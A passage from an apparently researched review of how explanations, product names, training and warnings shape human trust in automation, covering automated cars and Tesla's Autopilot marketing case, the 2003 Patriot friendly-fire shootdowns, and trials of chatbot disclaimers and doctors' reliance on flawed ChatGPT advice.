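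The second experiment combined the explanation with the practice, so it cannot show which of them helped. Participants in the first experiment also experienced a malfunction during practice but were not told the reason, and their trust still fell by 0.63 points. That suggests the explanation mattered more, although the comparison is between separate experiments. The benefit itself also needs confirming, because the researchers analysed each group separately. A significant fall among 11 people and a non-significant one among 12 do not establish that the two groups differed.

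Learning about the fault did not detectably lower trust before the drive. People who received the explanation rated their trust at 5.19 on average, compared with 5.33 for the others. This is somewhat reassuring for manufacturers, but an experiment of this size could easily have missed a drop of half a point.

It was reasonable for drivers to go on trusting this car because it handled its own malfunction safely, but doing so would be dangerous after a fault that the car did not detect. The experiments compared informed and uninformed drivers' trust ratings, not how quickly they noticed a problem or took over.

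Drivers may also misread a system that is working as designed. In the first experiment, average trust fell from 5.52 to 5.28 after the car asked the driver to take over at a planned limit, then returned to 5.52. An introduction could explain that a Level 3 car is supposed to make such requests to keep its driver safe.

Drivers may not retain what they learn from an introduction. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a review by researchers from several European universities and BMW, describes a study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015) of 15 people who were new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The participants read the relevant part of the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Their understanding of the system no longer included limitations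 that they had read about but never encountered on the road.

This is a serious problem for a one-off introduction, because the failures most important to cover are the ones drivers are least likely to meet. The review recommends measuring a driver's experience by the range of situations she has encountered rather than by distance, so someone who has driven thousands of kilometres on the same dry motorway would still count as a beginner in snow.

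### What drivers read into a name

Even drivers who skip the manual can hardly avoid the system's name. In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, conducted a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random, and was not told the brand of car or anything else about the system.

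The survey covered Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, and Traffic Jam Assist, a name both Audi and Acura used. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other systems. Autopilot also had the highest share of people who thought it would be safe to read, text, talk on a phone or look at the scenery. Six per cent of those asked about Autopilot thought they could take a nap, compared with 3% for the other systems.

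About 800 people answered questions about each name, so a 15-point gap is far too large to be chance. Because the names were assigned at random, it is reasonable to conclude that hearing "Autopilot" caused the difference. But the survey can't separate the meaning of the word from the reputation of the product. Tesla's system was already well known in 2018, and some people may have been recalling news stories or Elon Musk's claims about it. A made-up system called Autopilot might have produced a smaller gap.

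All five systems required an attentive driver, yet even for the systems with more modest names, 3% of people thought it was safe to nap. People could also be too cautious. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. But no more than a third of people thought doing so would be safe with it.

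Most of the people surveyed had never driven a car with a Level 2 system, and they were asked what would be safe, not what they would do. Körber and colleagues measured what people did, but they varied a whole introduction, not just a name. An experimenter could give everyone the same simulated Level 2 car, call it "Autopilot" for half of them and "driving assistant" for the rest, and record where they look and how quickly they take over. The name matters mainly to buyers if the difference in beliefs disappears once people have read the instructions and driven for an hour, but it matters to road safety if the two groups still differ in where they look.

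A better name may not be enough to correct a false impression. In a second IIHS study, eighty volunteers watched videos of the dashboard of a Mercedes with Level 2 automation, half of them after a brief lesson on its icons. Most people without the lesson had trouble telling when the lane-centring system had stopped steering. Many who had the lesson could tell, but often couldn't explain why the system had stopped. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect.

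### California's case against Tesla

In 2022, California passed a law that bars companies from naming or describing a driver-assistance feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car can drive itself. Lawmakers were partly responding to Tesla's branding, according to Law Commentary's *Tesla Faces License Suspension in California for Allegedly Misleading Autopilot Ads*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, was already pursuing Tesla. KSL's *California regulator claims Tesla falsely advertised Autopilot, Full Self-Driving* reports complaints dated 28 July 2022, while the DMV dates its accusations to November 2023. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), its claim concerned written marketing from May 2021 onwards, mostly on Tesla's website. The marketing used the names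 "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV argued that this presented the cars as autonomous, or potentially so, when they were not.

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision in November. The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December, concluding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were misleading and violated state law. According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the judge found "Autopilot" ambiguous, but said a reasonable person could take it to mean that the car did not need the driver's constant attention. The judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take that name literally.

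The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and said it would suspend the dealer licence for 30 days only if Tesla did not deal with its use of "Autopilot" within 60 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla avoided suspension. On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. But Tesla had also sued in the Superior Court of California to overturn the decision, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. In a 13 February filing, Tesla argued that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing clear and repeated statements that the car was not autonomous, according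 to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). Tesla wants the right to use both names again. The suit appears to be still undecided as of October 2026.

Tesla is right about a limit of the IIHS survey, whose respondents heard only a name. Owners also see a manual and warnings in the car, which may correct some owners' first impression of the name. But clear instructions aren't always effective. IIHS's president, David Harkey, noted that Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature" and that the message had not reached everybody.

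### From a misleading name to a crash

The DMV had to show that the advertising would mislead a reasonable person, but not that anyone had crashed as a result. Showing that the name caused a particular crash would require evidence that the driver formed a false belief about the car because of the name, paid less attention because of that belief, and crashed when an attentive driver would not have. It would also require evidence that the driver would probably have paid more attention if the system had been called something else.

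One of the fatal crashes IIHS mentions alongside its survey happened in Florida in March 2019, when a Tesla Model 3 drove under the side of a lorry, killing the car's driver. Federal investigators preliminarily found that Autopilot was on and that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. This suggests that the driver relied too heavily on the system, but it doesn't explain why. He may have believed what the name implied, or he may have known the rules and become complacent after many uneventful trips.

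The survey shows how hard it is to attribute one driver's behaviour to the system's name. Suppose that drivers act as the respondents answered, and that the name never makes anyone more careful. Out of 100 people driving with Autopilot, 48 would take their hands off the wheel. Under a name with a survey figure of 33%, 33 of them would still do so. The name Autopilot is then responsible for 15 of the 48, or 31%, and any one of them would probably have done the same under the other name. If the other name's figure were 20%, the share would be 28 of 48, or 58%. The share therefore depends on which name Autopilot is compared with, and it is doubtful that owners act as survey respondents answer.

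The first step, exposure to the claim, can be hard to prove even when nobody alleges a crash. In a separate suit, buyers said Tesla had misled them about whether its cars could fully drive themselves. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court would not let them sue as a class, because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website.

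In 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay $240 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026). But the verdict does not by itself separate the role of the name "Autopilot" from that of the system's design, its warnings or anything else the company did.

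The name could still be harmful. If it leads even a small share of drivers in a large fleet to look away, it could cause crashes that no one can trace to it. Detecting this effect would require comparing crash rates. Tesla's change of wording in California might make that possible, if researchers could compare new owners there with new owners in states where the marketing stayed the same, before and after the change. They would have to account for software updates and differences in traffic, and find buyers who did not already know the system as Autopilot.

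## Training missile crews and plant operators to trust or check automation

An army can decide what its operators learn, how they practise and when they may act on a system's output, whereas a car maker cannot make its customers read the manual. The US Army had this control over the crews of Patriot, an air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches missiles to intercept them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

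The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system, and some writers cite the shootdowns as examples of overreliance. But the system had also misclassified what it was tracking, communications were poor, and the rules allowed crews to fire in self-defence, so it is hard to say how much difference better training would have made.

### An automatic mode built for another war

Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He argues that the mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which works at lower altitudes where objects are much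 easier to mistake for one another.

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for people to control directly. According to Hawley, the Army came out of that war overconfident in the system, then cut training and assigned less experienced crews.

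MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. Those conclusions are based partly on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which Patriot sends a coded signal to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft with working equipment replies.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was heading straight for the battery. The Patriot system sent an identification friend-or-foe signal and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. They hit the Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator.

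*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings, reports that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The crew that fired on the Tornado had completed its training, which focused on generic threats rather than on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

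Firing doctrine and training made up one of eight contributory factors. The others were:

- Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The rules of engagement did not adequately protect a friendly aircraft that Patriot had misclassified.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
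- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, probably a loss of power.
- The planners of the aircraft's route had not taken the Patriot batteries into account.
- The instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading.

The board concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. It was less certain about the other factors, and said only that a better view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

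### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any further launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of what followed. One battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which recorded its path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were tracking one hostile missile. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

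Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

Both accounts begin with a false missile report, but they differ on whether anyone decided to fire. If Central Command was right, people accepted a wrong classification partly because two batteries gave the same result. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, since batteries with similar radars and software can easily make the same mistake. If Hawley was right, the fatal error was that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what his order would do. Training him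 to doubt Patriot's classifications might have made him hesitate, but he also needed practice with the modified procedure.

### The case against calling it automation bias

Hawley lists misuse of automation by Patriot crews as a major contributor to both shootdowns, but he blames the Army more than the crews, who did what they had been trained to do. A later Army inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that the Army had spent 12 years training Patriot's control officers mainly on ballistic missiles. The Army acknowledged in a briefing that some of the skills these officers needed to keep track of everything else in the air had atrophied.

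The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, put more weight on the equipment. Its task force found that encrypted IFF (identification friend or foe) had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that air-defence units could not share a reliable picture of the sky. It also criticised Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation, and the training that taught crews to trust the software. Relying on the system in this way suited a heavy missile attack, but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

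In a third friendly-fire incident in the same war, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. Patriot operators' trust in their software can't explain that incident. Failures of identification and communication can occur among aircrews as well as missile crews.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite the Patriot shootdowns as a case of automation bias. But their definition covers only errors where the operator had access to evidence against the system's output, and it excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload. They also discuss Lavender, an Israeli military system that listed targets in Gaza. If analysts could not reasonably have checked the lists in the time they had, they argue, the resulting deaths would show wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

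On that definition, the Tornado shootdown is a poor example. The lack of an IFF reply supported Patriot's classification of the aircraft as a missile, and the crew could not see the wider air picture and had a minute to act. Waiting would have given them the best evidence against the classification, but their training discouraged it, and it would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Jovchevski and colleagues write that investigators found operators had noticed the system was unreliable, but the published summaries from the RAF board and the Defense Science Board do not report this.

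The F/A-18 shootdown may be a better example of automation bias. An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Whether the director showed automation bias depends on what he could see in the seconds after launch, which is unclear from the published accounts.

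Parasuraman and Riley's term "abuse" fits what the Army did in both cases, because it automated a task without preparing operators for the work they still had to do. The operators did rely too much on the automation, but they were largely following Army policy.

Distrusting the automation would also have carried risks. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing even in self-defence without specific authorisation. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that authorisation. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done.

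### Told about failures, or shown one

The RAF board's criticism suggests exposing trainees to false alarms before they face one in combat. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this idea in a simulated process plant, where twenty-four people used an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. One group was only told that the aid could fail, while the other also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The experimenters recorded how many of the relevant readings people opened before accepting a diagnosis.

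People who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, although they still did not always check everything. The experiment provides evidence that exposure increased checking, but not that it reduced commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. People who made these errors tended to be those who had checked least, but this is a correlation. With so few participants, the experiment could have detected only a very large reduction in errors. For example, with 12 people in each group and one wrong diagnosis to catch, even if everyone in one group caught it, at least five in the other would have had to miss it for the difference to be statistically significant.

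The extra checking also occurred only when the aid gave a diagnosis. When it reported no fault, people who had met wrong diagnoses looked at the readings no more often than the others did. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey therefore ran a companion experiment on the other kind of failure, in which the aid fails to report a fault.

The analysis covered 23 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. They could click to see any reading for ten seconds, and had two smaller tasks to do at the same time. The experimenters warned all of them that the automated aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. In training, the aid then detected all ten faults for one group but missed two of the ten for the other, and the experimenters gave the second group feedback to make sure they noticed the misses.

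The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Only told about failures | Also met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
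| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Training in which the aid missed faults greatly reduced students' omission errors the first time it failed in the test. The percentages appear to represent 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. By the second miss, the group that had only heard a warning did almost as well, evidently because they had learned something from the first miss that they hadn't learned from the warning. Learning this way is harmless in a laboratory, but a Patriot crew that learns from its first failure in combat may already have killed someone.

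Experiencing missed faults had no detectable effect on commission errors. The comparison on the last fault is not clean, because by then the aid had twice failed to raise an alarm for every student in that session. Strikingly, about three-quarters of the students still followed its wrong diagnosis. The groups also did not differ in their checking before the first nine diagnoses, when only one group had experienced a failure.

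A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. These students needed practice in recognising a wrong diagnosis, because more checking would not have helped them.

Doubt about one of the aid's functions apparently did not spread to the other. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, doubt did spread from red cues to green ones. This may be because both colours relate to the same question, whereas noticing a fault and diagnosing it are separate tasks. Both experiments were small, and the life-support students took the test in the same session as their training, so it is unknown whether the benefit would last for months.

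Exposure reduced some errors but not others, which is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's view that training cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's lesson for student pilots showed the opposite pattern, reducing commission errors but not omission errors.

### When "unknown" does not mean "enemy"

Operators who are warned that a system can fail still don't know how often to expect it. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether telling people the failure rate helps, using an aid designed to prevent soldiers from shooting their own side. The aid interrogates a target and identifies it as a friend if it replies, or as "unknown" if it doesn't. An unknown target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken.

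Twenty-four people did a simulated identification task with and without an automated aid, whose reliability varied. Half were told how reliable the aid was, and the other half had to work that out for themselves. The experimenters measured reliance as a shift in response bias, here a person's readiness to treat a target as hostile. People who were told the aid's reliability adjusted this readiness more appropriately than the others did.

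The Tornado's missing reply was the same kind of evidence as "unknown", and its value depended on how many friendly aircraft failed to reply. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles. Suppose that one friendly sortie in 1,000 did not answer Patriot's signal. That would make 41 friendly tracks without a reply for nine missiles, so

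chance that a track without a reply is a missile = 9 / (9 + 41) = 18%

If one sortie in 100 failed to answer, the chance would be about 2%. It would exceed 50% only if fewer than about one in 4,600 failed to answer.

This simplifies the real task, because Patriot also considered a track's flight path, which made a missile more likely than these figures indicate. But the criteria were loose enough that a descending Tornado could meet them. Since all nine missiles were ballistic, anti-radiation missiles were presumably even rarer.

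The military had seen IFF perform badly in exercises, so it could have warned crews that a missing reply was weak evidence. It is less clear how the crew that shot down the Tornado could have used that warning. A warning that only shifts response bias makes a crew more reluctant to fire at any unknown track, including a real missile. To tell the Tornado from a missile, the crew also needed the IFF codes it lacked, a better view of the airspace or time to watch the flight path change.

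### Choosing which failures to practise

Telling operators about failures can change how readily they act on a signal, if they learn the correct failure rate. Experiencing a failure in training can also change where they look, but the Berlin experiments suggest that operators need to practice each kind of failure separately. A Patriot crew might practice with a friendly aircraft that does not reply to IFF, a missile track produced by interference, and an order to ready the launchers while the battery is in automatic mode.

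Hawley reports that Army training now includes incidents like those of 2003, and that instructors show trainees how to question Patriot's classifications. Yet similar errors still occurred in later tests of the system, especially when unscripted events put operators in situations they had not practised. Hawley also recommends keeping operators in the job longer, because the Army reassigns them before they become fully proficient.

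Trainers must also decide how often the system should fail during training. The life-support aid missed two of 10 faults in training and two of 14 in the test, so students learned a roughly accurate picture of its reliability. False alarms in real operations may be so rare that a trainee would never see one if training matched the true rate. If trainers make them common enough to practise on, crews may doubt correct alerts and fire too late. Trainers could reduce this risk by telling crews the true rate and by testing them on correct alerts as well as false ones.

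## Warnings and introductions for chatbot users

Most chatbot users get far less training than a missile crew. Most see an on-screen warning that the system makes mistakes, and some also see a short lesson or an advertisement that presents the chatbot as a tool or a friend. Companies can change any of these at little expense, but a change is only useful if it affects what people do when an answer is wrong.

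### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the standard wording with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three case descriptions, made deliberately ambiguous by including signs of two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis for each. The student then saw a message, attributed to ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct, and could switch. One group also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

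Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59.

That interval is too wide to support the claim in the paper's title. From a switching rate of 15.3%, an odds ratio of 0.46 would lower the rate to about 8%, and one of 2.59 would raise it to about 32%. These conversions are approximate because the ratio comes from a model that accounts for differences between students. The trial does not rule out that a notice could halve the amount of advice people accept, which could matter a great deal in a hospital. It does provide evidence against a much larger effect, such as a fall to 5%.

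The trial also can't show whether the notice improved students' ability to tell good advice from bad, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity. Both diagnoses were defensible, so neither switching nor staying could be scored as right or wrong. The trial could still show whether the notice changed how readily students accepted advice.

Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it. They cite a weight of advice of 0.15, against an average of 0.30 in earlier research. Weight of advice is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. With only two diagnoses, a student could move all the way or not at all, so the 0.15 is just the switching rate. It is at best loosely comparable with results from numerical estimates, where people can move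 part of the way. And a warning could still have lowered a rate of 15%. Students in both groups may also have known the standard warning from using ChatGPT, in which case the trial tested a reminder more than a warning.

The notice's one possible effect was on how often students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the notice gave an explanation, compared with 51% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059).

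### Where warnings have had some effect

Warnings helped more in other experiments. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) tested how a warning affected people's judgments of language-model text, some of which contained hallucinations (plausible but false statements). People who were warned rated the hallucinated text as less accurate, but their ratings of the genuine text did not change. The warning therefore improved sensitivity, an effect that Kıyak and colleagues' design could not have detected. But even with the warning, people detected only 32% of minor hallucinations and 57% of major ones.

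The task may explain part of that success. People judging a text's accuracy are already looking for errors, and a warning prompts them to look harder. Someone who asks a chatbot which train to catch is trying to plan a trip and probably isn't looking for errors.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people tasks closer to ordinary use and paid them a bonus for correct answers. Participants answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They first answered each question alone, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the advice with a constant disclaimer encouraging them to verify it. A third saw it with the words the model was least sure of highlighted,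 and a fourth saw advice that implied an answer without stating it.

All three interventions mostly made people rely less on both good and bad advice. Only the disclaimer helped people follow the model when it was right and their own judgment when it was wrong, and only on the LSAT questions. Perhaps this is because people who doubt the advice can check each step against the LSAT argument, while looking at a jar for longer reveals little about the beans at the back. Bo and colleagues did not test that explanation, and with two tasks, three interventions and several measures, one favourable result could be due to chance.

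Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had decided well. In some conditions, it rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly. Similarly, the warning in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment improved people's opinion of their decisions more than it improved the decisions.

### Doctors with twenty hours of training

A training course might do more than a one-sentence warning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

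The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference materials and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT. The experimenters gave 22 of the doctors unaltered, error-free recommendations and gave the other 22 recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in then scored the doctor's reasoning, including the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

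| | Error-free advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If the whole loss came from those three, the doctors' reasoning scores on them dropped by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have read the flawed advice.

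So trained doctors were still misled when they were free to ignore the advice. How much the training protected them is unknown, because every doctor in the trial had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 28 points on the flawed cases, or more. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), describes a study of automation bias among doctors, not a test of the course. Testing the course would have required two more groups, made up of untrained doctors who saw the same good and bad advice.

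The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the harm may have been smaller than it looks. The comparison group received correct advice on the same three cases where the other group received wrong advice. Suppose doctors working alone would have scored 75% on those cases, and that correct advice raised the score to 90% while wrong advice lowered it to 62%. Of the 28-point gap, 15 points would then be help that one group missed, and only 13 would be harm from the wrong advice. Anyone who makes sensible use of good advice will do worse when the advice is bad, so some gap is expected even among careful doctors.

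### Doubting, checking and relying

A doctor who ends up with the wrong diagnosis may never have doubted the advice. Or she may have doubted it and had no time to look anything up, or looked it up and missed the error. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, argue that researchers have often run these possibilities together. Their review concerns chatbots that an organisation offers as a source of information, such as an airline's service chatbot or an employer's guide to its own policies, though most of the evidence comes from other settings. It separates three outcomes:

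- Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking.
- Verification is checking the answer against another source. A person can attempt it and still fail to find the error.
- Reliance is whether the answer affects the person's decision. (This is broader than acting without checking, since it includes an answer that someone checked and then used.)

A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds may doubt the answer but buy the ticket anyway, or read the refund policy but miss the relevant clause. She may also reject a correct answer because she dislikes chatbots, without checking the policy. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Having the correct information available helps little if the customer has no reason to doubt the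 chatbot's answer.

Blanchard and colleagues classify all 18 studies they list as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. Kıyak and colleagues' trial is among those that measured only reliance. Its null result could equally mean that the notice raised no doubts or that it raised doubts the students could not settle, because the cases were ambiguous and they had nothing to check the advice against.

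Two studies in the review show why the separation is useful. Spearing and colleagues found that discrediting AI as a source made people trust it less in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims it had generated. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 77 people did tasks such as planning a trip with a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Records of their on-screen activity showed that people who relied on the model too heavily tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip reading the task properly. Some hesitated over the false information, then accepted it. They already had the doubt that a warning is meant to create, so an easier way to check the information might have helped them more than a warning.

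### Learning what to ask

Users can also avoid a wrong answer by not asking a chatbot the question. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested brief materials on asking ChatGPT about health. Six members of the public helped design the materials. The experimenters randomly assigned 619 Australian adults to see an animation, a set of images or neither, and analysed the answers of 592. Participants had no university education and had used ChatGPT in the previous six months.

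For the main outcome, people rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT in seven situations, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). Three situations were riskier: asking for advice about a specific treatment, asking what a blood test result meant, and asking whether symptoms called for a doctor. The other four included learning about a health condition and putting reliable information into simpler words.

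| | Animation | Images | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask riskier questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask less risky questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |
| Knowledge about ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.70 | 3.14 |

People who saw the materials became warier of the riskier questions but not of the others. The 95% interval for the riskier questions was 2.27 to 2.56 after the animation and 2.98 to 3.27 without any materials, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Lee and See would call this specificity, and none of the general warnings produced a similar effect. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject matter of the questions to see whether people are more careful with some kinds than others. Ayre and colleagues did vary it, but they measured people's plans to ask the questions, not how carefully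 people treated the answers.

Participants' stated plans are weak evidence of how they would behave. They had just learned which questions were risky and then rated questions of exactly those kinds, so some may have repeated the lesson without meaning to follow it. Someone with a worrying rash at midnight may ask anyway, and the trial provides no evidence about what they would do with the answer. Two-fifths of the participants had not asked ChatGPT any health questions in the previous six months, so their plans were hypothetical.

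Whether avoiding the riskier questions is good for people depends on what they do instead and on how good the chatbot is. A study by Bean and colleagues, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, supports caution. When 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios, those assisted by a language model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources. The models alone identified one in 94.9% of cases. If users benefit so little from a capable model, they lose little by using other resources. But such lessons go out of date quickly. Ayre and colleagues wrote their main messages between November 2023 and May 2024 and acknowledge that the skills people need will change with the technology.

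### Describing the chatbot's motives or role

The company that posts a disclaimer usually also advertises the product, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that the advertising can suppress the doubts the disclaimer is supposed to raise. Advertising often suggests to users what kind of thing the chatbot is and what intentions it has toward them, but it seldom gives an error rate.

In an early experiment, reported in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave people the same chatbot but told some that it was caring, others that it was manipulative, and others that it had no motives. The description affected how trustworthy, empathetic and effective users found the chatbot. These opinions can't show whether anyone would have acted on more of its advice.

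Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, measured opinions and reliance. They made three videos, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

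In the first study, run in November 2024, 470 Americans without specialist knowledge watched one of the videos or none. They then rated on a seven-point scale how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from doing computations to feeling tired. People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The video raised ratings of cognitive capacities such as remembering (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones such as having intentions (2.15 against 1.62), but not bodily ones. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a new sample nine months later.

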